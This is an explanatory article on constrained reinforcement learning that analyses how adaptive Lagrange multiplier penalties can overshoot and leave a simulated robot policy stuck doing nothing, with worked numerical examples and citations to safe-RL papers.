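# Why adaptive safety penalties can train a policy to do nothing

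## How does an adaptive penalty teach a policy to respect a limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action (nowadays mostly a neural network), and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Constrained training adds a second number, the *cost*, which counts events the designer wants to keep rare, and a *cost limit*, the highest average cost allowed. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost at or below the limit.

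A small robot on a flat floor earns reward for moving towards a goal circle, and when it gets there a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles on the floor are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but every time step inside one adds 1 to the cost. Sometimes the quickest way to the goal runs through a hazard, so earning reward faster means incurring more cost.

This is one of the tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019 and that became a common test bed for constrained training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, so the robot could act unsafely in one step out of forty. Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, runs on an up-to-date physics simulator and adds more robots, more tasks and settings with several agents (Ji, Zhang and colleagues,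 *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023).

The limit applies to the average cost, so a single episode may exceed it. The policy also doesn't need to bring the average below the limit. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A robot that reduces its cost from 25 to 0 has therefore gained nothing its designer asked for, and it may have given up a lot of reward to do so.

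### From a limit to a penalty

Write J_R(π) for the average total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) for its average total cost, and d for the limit. The constrained problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a side condition. The standard way round this is to move the condition into the objective, with a weight λ that is never negative. The weight is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the new objective is the *Lagrangian*:

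L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The policy trains on an altered reward, the original minus λ for each unit of cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) notes that any existing algorithm for unconstrained problems can train the policy on this reward.

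This gives the same answer as the constrained problem if, for every policy, we pick the λ that makes L as small as possible. Under a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 40 has a violation of 15, and raising λ lowers its score without bound. A policy with a cost of 20 has a bracket of −5, so any positive λ would raise its score. The smallest value therefore comes at λ = 0, where L is just the reward. Policies over the limit score minus infinity and all others score their reward, so maximizing the score is the same as solving the original problem.

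Nobody computes that inner minimum for every policy. Primal-dual training takes small steps in turn instead. It improves the policy for a while at the current λ, measures the average cost, and then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is a step size the designer picks. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured cost of 60 raises λ by 0.35 and a measured cost of 10 lowers it by 0.15. The max keeps λ from falling below zero, because a negative λ would reward the robot for driving into hazards. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the same rule. Each update adds the newest violation to the current λ, so λ amounts to a running total of past violations.

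The convergence theory requires the policy to settle on a fast timescale while the multiplier moves on a slow one. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces this requirement to a 2005 result by Borkar. Real training runs only approximate it, since the policy takes a limited number of steps between multiplier updates and is rarely optimal for the current λ.

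OmniSafe divides the policy's training objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates from becoming too large when λ is large. The division doesn't change the balance between reward and cost. At λ = 9, reward has a tenth of the weight and cost has nine tenths.

### The multiplier as a price

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine once, and if trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained training, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

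For the robot, λ is the amount of reward deducted for each step inside a hazard. Suppose a shortcut takes four steps through a hazard and gains 2 units of reward. The shortcut is worth taking only while the total penalty, 4λ, is less than 2, so λ must be below 0.5. Once λ rises above 0.5, training should eliminate that shortcut, while shortcuts that gain more reward per hazardous step remain until λ reaches their own break-even points. The *optimal multiplier*, λ*, is the value of λ at the solution of the constrained problem. When the limit restricts the robot, λ* is the penalty per step at which the best policy reaches the limit without exceeding it.

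Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a mathematics text from Queen Mary University of London, shows that it equals the rate at which the best achievable result improves when the limit loosens slightly. If one more unit of allowed cost would let the best policy earn 0.5 more reward, λ* is 0.5.

Spoor and colleagues trained policies on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted the reward each policy reached against its cost. The slope of the curve at a given cost shows how much reward is gained per unit of additional cost. The slopes differed between tasks and along the curve of a single task, so a λ that suits a cost limit of 25 may be quite wrong for a limit of 10 on the same task.

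When the limit doesn't restrict the robot, the shadow price (the multiplier λ*) is zero. Suppose the hazards lie off every useful route, so that the policy with the highest reward has a cost of only 10 under a limit of 25. Raising the limit to 30 would not increase the reward. The general rule is called *complementary slackness*. At the solution, the cost equals the limit, the multiplier is zero, or both. In symbols, λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0, where π* is the best policy within the limit.

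The condition can be used to check whether a policy and a value of λ form a solution. Suppose a robot stands still, with a cost of 0 under a limit of 25, while λ is 5. That pair cannot be the solution, because the limit isn't binding and λ isn't zero. Standing still with λ at zero isn't a solution either if the robot could get more reward by moving. The basic update moves λ in the right direction, since J_C − d is −25 and λ falls at every step. Problems arise if λ falls too slowly, or if the policy no longer responds once λ has fallen.

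### Why adapt the multiplier at all?

Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to choose λ by hand. First, a designer can't determine before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not address safety during training.

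A good fixed penalty weight quickly gets harder to find as rules are added. Roy and colleagues, working on video game characters, trained an agent to navigate to a goal under rules such as staying out of lava, and tried seven penalty weights for each rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that kept the rules and did the task well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. Spoor and colleagues quote earlier theorists as saying that finding λ* "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

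The most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive penalties comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 hit it. With the five smallest, the multiplier grew too slowly to get there before training ended. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, but they argue that a penalty weight usually has to be chosen more precisely than a step size.

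That is good evidence for adapting λ, but a small classification task is a mild test, and adapting λ is harder in practice with robots. According to OmniSafe, these methods are sensitive to their settings. With a large initial λ or a large step size, the agent may end up with low reward, and with small ones it may break the limit. The designer therefore still has to tune these settings, and setting them too high can push the policy towards doing too little.

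A fixed weight can also fail even when it is set to the correct value, λ*. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52 and λ* is about 0.58. Suppose we replace the limit with a fixed penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, including λ*, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is zero but the original objective, cos x, is at its worst. No weight gives a solution in between. This happens because the problem is not convex. In convex problems, the constrained solution does minimise the penalised objective at λ*.

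In theory, the good case mostly applies to robots. Spoor and colleagues cite a proof by Paternain and others that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, meaning that the best value obtainable through the Lagrangian equals the best reward within the limit. In its simplest form, that result covers the whole space of policies, but a neural network trained by small steps explores only part of it. The toy example's jump from full violation to zero cost may therefore still be relevant to robots, though it doesn't prove anything about them.

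### Inaction collapse

Constrained training sometimes produces a robot that hardly moves, so it hits no hazards and reaches no goals. We call this *inaction collapse* when training settles on a policy with almost no cost and almost no reward, although a better policy within the limit exists. If the limit is strict enough, standing still may be the best the robot can do, and then nothing has gone wrong with the training.

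Inaction collapse is not an established term, and the related terms in the literature have slightly different meanings. Spoor and colleagues write that too high a λ can lead to "overly conservative policies with poor returns", which covers anything from slight overcaution to complete inaction. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes overshoot into the interior of the feasible region, where a multiplier that is too large or falls too slowly enforces the constraint beyond the level the designer set. This overshoot can be brief and harmless, and it becomes inaction collapse only if the policy ends up doing nothing and stays that way.

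The closest match is the "trivial behavior" that Roy and colleagues saw when they imposed five rules on their agent at once. The agent kept all the rules but completely failed to reach its goal, and they remark that it is very hard to move away from such behaviour without breaking the rules. When they also required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, training found a policy that met every requirement, so a better policy within the limits did exist. It is less clear whether an oversized multiplier caused the failure, since they had normalised the multipliers to keep them bounded.

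Two other failures of primal-dual training are easy to confuse with collapse. One is oscillation, in which the cost repeatedly crosses the limit and the multiplier λ rises and falls after it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a run in which a four-legged robot has to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillate throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. That policy repeatedly breaks the limit but still responds to λ, whereas a collapsed policy has stopped responding or responds too weakly to recover before training ends.

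Numerical divergence is a failure of the learning process itself. Roy and colleagues deliberately caused it by giving an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then replacing it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew without bound, the error of the network that estimates future returns became very large, and performance dropped sharply. On a plot of reward alone, this could look like inaction collapse, but after divergence the policy is no longer a sensible response to any penalty. A robot that stands still under a huge λ is close to optimal for that penalty, and its value estimates may be accurate.

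## How do early violations push the multiplier too high?

Written out over K updates, and ignoring the floor at zero for the moment, the basic update gives

λ_K = λ_0 + η[(J_C,1 − d) + (J_C,2 − d) + … + (J_C,K − d)].

The current policy affects only the last term. Suppose two robots both have a cost of 25 today, exactly at the limit. The first has had that cost since training began, so its λ is still zero. The second spent its first 20 updates at a cost of 100 and, with η = 0.01, has a λ of 15. Neither λ will change while the cost stays at 25, so two equally safe robots train under very different penalties. Sohrabi and colleagues note that λ depends on the whole course of training and is large after a long period of violation.

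λ cannot fall below zero, so a robot that stays well under the limit for a thousand updates builds up no margin against later violations. If it then starts hitting hazards, λ rises at once. Staying under the limit lowers λ only after violations have raised it.

### Windup

Control engineers know this problem well. Suppose a controller sets a heater's power according to the accumulated temperature error, so that every minute the room is too cold adds to a running total. This is called *integral control*. If the room starts out very cold, the heater soon reaches full power, but the error keeps adding to the total. By the time the room is warm, the total is so large that the heater stays at full power until the room has been too hot for long enough to bring the total back down. Stooke and colleagues point out that the basic update for λ is also an integral controller, with cost in place of temperature.

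This build-up is called *windup*. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to saturation. Once a device reaches its limit, its output stops responding to the error, but the controller's sum of past errors keeps growing. One of the oldest remedies feeds the difference between the requested and delivered output back into the controller, and the weight on that difference determines how quickly the controller recovers.

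The parallel with λ is inexact because λ has no maximum, but its effect on the policy does level off in programs that divide the training objective by 1 + λ. The weight on cost is then 94% of the total at λ = 15 and 97% at λ = 30, so doubling λ changes the training signal very little but doubles how far λ later has to fall. The common algorithms TRPO and PPO also limit how far the policy can move in one update, so a larger penalty can't make the robot learn to avoid hazards much faster.

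An untrained policy is close to the worst case. Its violations can be large, and they last until it has learned to avoid hazards, however high λ is by then. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, report that the accumulated term usually grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is relatively unsafe. (They replace the sum with a weighted average, one of several measures that a later section takes up.)

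*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) describes the same early growth in λ, but with the roles of reward and cost reversed. The robots had to minimise effort while earning at least a set amount of reward, so λ was the weight on reward. Because an untrained robot can't yet do the task, λ could grow very large before the robot learned, which made training unstable. An oversized λ here pushes the robot to pursue the task and ignore effort, so it wouldn't produce inaction.

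But some untrained robots start under the limit. A robot that can't walk yet may not reach many hazards. In one experiment by Stooke and colleagues, a four-legged robot's cost rose towards the limit from below as it learned. In such cases, the violations that raise λ may come later, once the robot has learned to move towards goals but not yet to avoid hazards.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a cost of 100 for its first 20 updates, with a cost limit d = 25, a multiplier learning rate η = 0.01 and a multiplier λ that starts at 0. Each update adds 0.01 × 75 = 0.75, so λ reaches 15. If the cost then drops to 0 and stays there, each update subtracts 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, and λ takes 60 updates to return to 0.

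Under stricter limits the same 20 updates have much longer consequences:

| Cost limit d | λ after 20 updates at cost 100 | Fall per update at cost 0 | Updates to return to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 0.25 | 60 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.10 | 180 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.05 | 380 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 0.01 | 1,980 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | never |

The peak hardly differs between the rows. Nearly all the difference comes from the fall. In general, n updates at cost J_C raise λ by nη(J_C − d), and each update at zero cost lowers it by ηd. Dividing the first by the second gives the unwinding time:

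unwinding time = n(J_C − d)/d.

λ can rise much faster than it can fall, because each update changes it according to how far the robot's cost is from the limit d. Cost can't go below zero, so the robot can never be more than d under the limit, but it can be very far over. With a limit of 25, a robot that spent all 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode inside a hazard would exceed the limit by 975. Undoing one update at that level of violation would take 39 updates of perfect safety.

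The step size η cancels out of the formula, so for a given history of costs, a smaller η lowers the peak of λ but doesn't reduce the number of updates λ takes to return to zero. The robot can start moving again before then, once λ is low enough that the reward for moving outweighs the penalty. If that happens at λ = 0.5, the wait in the first row is 58 updates instead of 60.

Whether 1,980 updates is a long time depends on the length of the run. In one experiment by Stooke and colleagues, the first 500 updates took about 7 million simulated steps. The whole run took 40 million steps, or roughly 2,900 updates at that rate, so 60 updates are about 2% of training and 1,980 are more than two thirds.

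The example assumes that the cost falls to zero, which makes λ fall fastest. If the cost instead settles at a value c between zero and the limit d, λ takes n(J_C − d)/(d − c) updates to come back down. A robot that settles at a cost of 20 under a limit of 25 needs 300 updates instead of 60, but it is still moving and may be earning a good reward in the meantime.

With a limit of zero, λ can never go down. Such a limit is realistic because "never do this" is a natural way to state a safety rule. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires safety in every state the robot visits. One standard way to express this is to set a limit of zero on the discounted count of future violations from each state. That count is never negative, so an update that adds a multiple of it can raise a multiplier but not lower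 it. Other measures of safety avoid the problem because they take negative values when the robot is far enough from danger.

### Why the multiplier peaks late

Overshoot usually happens because λ keeps rising while the cost falls gradually toward the limit. Suppose that after the first 20 updates the cost falls from 100 by 2.5 per update. It takes another 30 updates to reach the limit of 25, and in that time λ rises from 15 to about 26. λ peaks just as the robot comes within the limit. The robot is now safe enough, but the penalty is the largest of the run, which pushes the cost further down.

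A short derivation turns this into a general result. In 1987, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied a method that adjusts the solution and the multiplier continuously and at the same time. Their problem is to minimise a function f(θ) subject to g(θ) = 0. For the robot, θ stands for the policy's parameters, f is minus the reward, and g is the violation J_C − d. The condition g = 0 means that the robot uses its limit exactly. A prime marks a rate of change during training, and ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which a function increases fastest. The two updates are

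θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g,

λ′ = ηg.

The first changes the policy to improve the penalised objective, and the second is the familiar rule for λ. Taking the rate of change of the first equation gives

θ″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)θ′ − λ′∇g,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. Replacing λ′ with ηg and moving everything to one side gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + ηg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

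This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The θ″ term is the inertia, which appears because λ controls how fast the policy changes and λ itself takes time to change. The middle term is the friction, or damping, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards g = 0. The pull grows with the size of the violation and with η.

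Platt and Barr prove convergence by tracking the system's total energy. The kinetic energy is half the squared speed of θ, and the potential energy is ηg²/2. Their sum changes at the rate −θ′Aθ′, so it keeps falling if A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction. If the system also stays bounded, it comes to rest at a solution that meets the constraint.

The simplest case has one parameter, a reward term with constant curvature h, and a cost that changes by a for each unit of θ. The equation can then be written for the violation alone:

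g″ + hg′ + ηa²g = 0.

Its solutions grow or decay at the rates (−h ± √(h² − 4ηa²))/2, a formula that Sohrabi and colleagues also give as a special case of their method. If η is less than h²/(4a²), the square root is real and the violation dies away without oscillating. If η is larger, the cost swings back and forth across the limit. With h = 0.1, a = 1 and η = 1, each swing is 73% as large as the one a full cycle earlier. With h = 0 there is no damping, so the swings never die out. Platt and Barr saw this in one of their tests, where the linear objective had no curvature, and they had to add a damping term, which a later section covers.

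The multiplier λ lags the violation g because λ′ = ηg. λ rises as long as the violation is positive, so it can only peak when the violation returns to zero. In an undamped oscillation, that happens a quarter of a cycle after the violation peaks.

This model treats training as smooth and continuous, requires the cost to equal the limit, and has no floor at zero. It also assumes that the policy always responds to λ, so a policy pushed far below the limit eventually comes back. The model therefore explains the overshoot but not why a robot might stay still after λ has fallen, which the next section discusses.

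### What makes the overshoot larger or smaller

According to Platt and Barr, strengthening the constraint, which works like raising the step size η, first causes damped oscillation, then faster oscillation and slower convergence. Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of step sizes on a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50. As the step size grew, the oscillations became quicker, as the theory predicts, but they also became smaller and eventually disappeared. Reward fell at large step sizes. On a similar task, a step size of 0.1 made the multiplier λ swing between its extremes from one update to the next. The cost stayed under control, but the robot had little chance to learn the task. The lower reward in these experiments doesn't mean that the robots did nothing.

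Starting the multiplier at λ_0 instead of 0 adds λ_0/(ηd) updates to the unwinding time. With η = 0.01, starting at 5 adds 20 updates when the limit is 25, and 500 when it is 1. Stooke and colleagues note that λ can drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimises the policy. An untrained robot still has a large violation when λ starts at λ*, so the update raises λ further.

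Overestimating the cost by a constant b has the same effect on λ as lowering the limit by b, because the update uses J_C + b − d instead of J_C − d. An overestimate of 20 turns a limit of 25 into a limit of 5, and the unwinding time in the example rises from 60 updates to 380. If the overestimate is 25 or more, λ never falls. Underestimating the cost raises the effective limit, which lets the robot exceed the real one.

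Some algorithms are more prone to such errors than others. OmniSafe's multiplier update uses the average cost of episodes the robot has completed, which is noisy but doesn't depend on a learned prediction. Algorithms that reuse old data often rely on a network that predicts cost, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) blame inaccurate predictions for unstable multipliers. Sometimes the overestimate is deliberate. LAMBDA, an earlier method discussed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022), trains on the worst cost among several simulated futures. Its policies end up below the allowed cost, and a less pessimistic method might earn more reward within the same limit.

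Random errors can also push λ too high, especially under strict limits. With d = 1, one unlucky batch of episodes with an average cost of 50 raises λ by 0.49, and it then takes 49 updates at zero cost to undo the increase.

Whether a λ of 15 is large depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ* becomes ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues ran the same task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and training went very differently each time. With the larger rewards, training behaved as though the settings for λ had been divided by 10, while the smaller rewards made the same settings in effect ten times as aggressive. When they rescaled the cost term by the ratio of the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, the three runs became nearly identical.

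The balance between reward and penalty can also shift within a single run. An untrained robot typically earns little reward, so even with a moderate λ, the penalty for moving may exceed any reward it could gain.

Many programs use an optimiser such as Adam to set the size of each step. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The gradient for λ is the violation. If the violation stays the same for a while, the division cancels its size and each step is about equal to the learning rate, so a steady violation of 1 raises λ as fast as a steady violation of 75.

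OmniSafe updates λ with a separate optimiser, so the basic formula holds exactly only when that optimiser is plain gradient descent. How long λ takes to fall back therefore depends partly on which optimiser the program uses.

In the worked example, Adam with its usual settings (averaging factors of 0.9 and 0.999) delays the fall in λ but can soften the penalty when the limit is strict. With a limit of 25, λ keeps rising for 12 updates after the cost has dropped to zero, because Adam's average still includes the earlier violations. It peaks more than a fifth higher than under the plain rule and returns to zero after about 70 updates instead of 60. With a limit of 1, λ keeps rising for 42 updates but returns to zero after roughly 670, compared with 1,980 under the plain rule. Adam doesn't help when the limit is zero, because the violation is never negative and so λ never falls.

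Sohrabi and colleagues found something similar outside reinforcement learning, when they trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of the weights in its restricted layers active. Both Adam and the plain rule overshot early on, and the classifier became much sparser than it had to be. Adam's multiplier then fell quickly. With the same learning rate, the plain rule finished 13.9 percentage points below the limit and Adam finished 2.6 points below. Adam was hard to tune, though. The smallest learning rate left the classifier almost 22 points above the limit, middling ones brought it close, and the largest left it more than 5 points below.

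### Why convergence proofs need a slow multiplier

Finding λ* would be easy if the policy were always the best one for the current λ. Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Its slope is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that λ. The basic update would therefore move λ down the slope of D towards λ*.

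The argument fails when the policy lags behind λ. The measured cost then comes from a policy that is still adapting to earlier values of λ, so it may move λ in the wrong direction. In the worked example, λ reaches 0.75 after one update. If λ* is 0.5, that is already too high, but the robot hasn't had time to learn, so its cost is still 100 and λ rises for another 19 updates.

Convergence proofs rule this out by requiring the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. In the standard condition, both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero. The policy then adapts almost instantly relative to λ. Similarly, the violation in the one-parameter oscillator stops oscillating once η is below h²/(4a²).

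Stooke and colleagues observe that when the multiplier λ rises slowly, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. With η = 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a violation of 75 raises λ by only 0.0075 per update. After 20 updates λ is 0.15, so there is no overshoot, but it takes 67 updates to reach 0.5, and the robot drives through hazards for much of that time. This may only waste computing time in a simulator, but it could cause collisions on a real robot.

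A slow multiplier is also slow to come down if it overshoots. Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability of these methods to the multiplier lagging behind rapid changes in the policy, which makes training alternate between broken limits and excessive caution. The worked example starts with the opposite problem, because the multiplier rises too fast for a policy that has yet to learn. Once the robot has become safe, λ lags behind the policy. The same step size has to work in both phases, and whatever its value, λ can fall by at most ηd per update under the basic rule.

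## Why can training settle on doing nothing?

In the worked example, λ has reached 15 by the time the robot stops hitting hazards. Whether moving is still worthwhile at that penalty depends on how much reward a policy earns for each unit of cost.

Take an active policy with total reward R and total cost C, and compare it with inaction, which has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. Their scores under the Lagrangian are

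active policy: R − λ(C − d)

inaction: 0 − λ(0 − d) = λd.

The active policy's score minus inaction's is R − λC, so the active policy scores higher when λ is below R/C and inaction scores higher when λ is above it. The limit d cancels out because every policy gets the same credit λd. Loosening the limit therefore doesn't make the active policy more attractive at a given λ, and only affects how λ changes from there.

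Suppose a clumsy policy earns 5 units of reward at a cost of 100. Its threshold, the λ above which doing nothing scores higher, is 0.05. A skilled policy that earns 25 at a cost of 25 has a threshold of 1 and stays within the cost limit of 25. At λ = 15, reward minus penalty is −1,495 for the clumsy policy, −350 for the skilled one and 0 for doing nothing, so doing nothing scores highest even though the skilled policy meets the limit.

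The usual division by 1 + λ does not change the threshold, but at λ = 15 reward gets only 1/16 of the weight. The skilled policy's 25 units of reward count for about 1.6 in the update, and its cost counts for about 23.4. An error of 2 in the estimated cost is enough to outweigh all the reward.

The largest λ an agent can tolerate varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested trained agents at eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised reward at multipliers up to 1 in a simple grid-like task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler point-shaped robot with the same kind of goal.

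At the correct multiplier, λ\*, inaction never outscores the best policy within the limit. With no duality gap, the highest score at λ\* equals R\*, the best reward within the limit. Inaction scores λ\*d, which can't exceed R\*, so λ\* ≤ R\*/d. When the limit restricts the robot, the best policy has a cost of exactly d, and inaction outscores it only when λ is above R\*/d. Inaction can therefore tie with the best policy at λ\*, but can beat it only if λ overshoots λ\*. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general bound, in which any policy with a cost strictly below the limit can take the place of inaction. If the skilled policy above is the best one available, λ\* is at most 1, so a λ of 15 is at least 15 times too large.

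### When moving costs nothing

Some policies have no threshold. A robot that earns 10 units of reward without entering a hazard scores 10 more than a motionless one, whatever λ is. If such a policy exists, inaction is not optimal at any penalty, and a robot that settles on inaction has failed to learn. A policy with a small cost can also beat inaction at a high penalty. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 20, so the policy still beats inaction at λ = 15.

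This probably applies to many navigation tasks, where a robot that takes a detour around the hazards can still collect some reward.

Designers of legged robots have run into the same failure with penalties they set by hand, so an overshooting multiplier could not have caused it. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes training ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to move at a commanded speed, with penalties on the torque and speed of its joints. With low penalties the robot moved unnaturally, and with high penalties it stood still. The paper attributes the standing still to a local minimum, meaning that it was better than any similar behavior, though not better than every other behavior. Starting the penalties at 30% of their strength and raising them gradually solved the problem. The robot learned to walk first and was still walking when the penalties were close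 to full strength.

That last detail suggests that the full penalties hadn't made standing better than walking, but that training couldn't get from standing to walking. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem on another four-legged robot, which could learn to ignore the commanded speed because standing still improved several penalty terms at once. In that work, the penalties started from zero. Neither case is evidence about windup, but both show that a robot can get stuck doing nothing when a better policy exists.

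### Why a motionless robot stays motionless

λ falls while the robot stands still, but a lower penalty only helps if the policy responds to it.

Suppose λ is back at zero and the robot stands perfectly still in every episode. Each episode has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely if they led to better results than average. Here all the results are the same, so the expected update is zero whether λ is 0 or 15.

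A robot's policy usually draws each movement at random from a bell curve, and training can adjust the curve's width as well as its centre. While λ is high, random movements tend to add more penalty than reward, so training narrows the curve. By the time λ has come down, the robot may hardly try anything new.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse the same problem for policies that choose from a list of actions. Each action has a number, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. With exact gradients, the logit θ(a) of action a changes at the rate

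θ′(a) = π(a)U(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the action and U(a) is its *advantage*, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average. A rare action therefore learns slowly even if it is very good. The dominant action learns fast, and it has a positive advantage whenever the alternatives pull the average down.

To apply this to the robot, treat standing still, moving clumsily and moving skilfully as three options, and let λ be 0.5. Skilled movement is now the best of the three. Suppose the policy still chooses inaction 98% of the time:

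| Option | Probability | Reward minus penalty | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 98% | 0 | 0.61 | +0.60 |
| Move clumsily | 1.5% | −45 | −44.39 | −0.67 |
| Move skilfully | 0.5% | 12.5 | 13.11 | +0.07 |

The clumsy attempts make the logit for standing still rise about nine times as fast as the logit for the best option. Without those attempts, the policy's average would be slightly above zero, and standing still would have a negative advantage.

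Mei and Osband call the effect *self-trapping*. Training of this kind eventually reaches the best action, but it can take exponentially long. In their example, three actions were worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy started with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Even with exact gradients, the policy took over 7,000 iterations to escape from an inferior action. A robot has to estimate its gradients from samples, and if only one episode in 200 is skilled, a batch of 30 contains no skilled episodes 86% of the time.

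Their remedy reduces the weight of actions that are rare and worse than average. In theory, this removes the trap for simple lists of actions. The guarantee can fail with a neural network, but in a test on recognising handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary one.

The table also understates the robot's difficulty by treating skilled driving as an option it can simply pick. The robot usually has to learn that skill through clumsy attempts, which in the worked example beat doing nothing only once λ is below 0.05. If the cost stays at zero, λ falls below the skilled threshold after 57 updates and the clumsy one after 60. With η a tenth as large, λ peaks at 1.5 and falls below the two thresholds after 21 and 59 updates. For most of those 59 updates, skilled driving would beat doing nothing, but the clumsy attempts needed to learn it would not.

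Even after λ has fallen to 0, a single update can raise it again. If the robot starts moving again at a cost of 100, the next update raises λ to 0.75, fifteen times the clumsy threshold.

### The jump between extremes

Even a policy that responds perfectly to λ may never settle. Suppose the robot has only one way to move, with a reward of 50 and a cost of 50 per episode, and the limit on average cost is 25. Moving in every episode breaks the limit, and standing still earns nothing. The best solution is to move in a random half of the episodes, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 25.

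The threshold R/C and λ\* are both 1. The best response is to move in every episode at λ = 0.99 and never to move at λ = 1.01. At exactly 1, moving, not moving and every mixture of the two score the same, so the penalised objective gives the policy no reason to prefer the half-and-half mixture.

If the policy always responds at once, with η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.9, the robot moves and exceeds the limit by 25, which raises λ to 1.15. The robot then stops, λ falls back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats forever. The average over time is exactly the constrained optimum, but each policy in the cycle either exceeds the limit or does nothing, and which kind the designer gets depends on when training stops.

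Here the Lagrangian gives the right value, 25, but doesn't identify the policy, whereas in the earlier example with cos x, no penalty weight gave the right value. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that, in general, the best policy under a cost limit has to be random. But at any fixed λ, the robot faces an ordinary problem with a single reward, and such problems always have a best policy that isn't random. So a designer who knew λ\* and trained on it as a fixed penalty could still end up with the wrong policy. Researchers use the term *scalarization fallacy* for the belief that the right fixed penalty is enough to produce the right policy.

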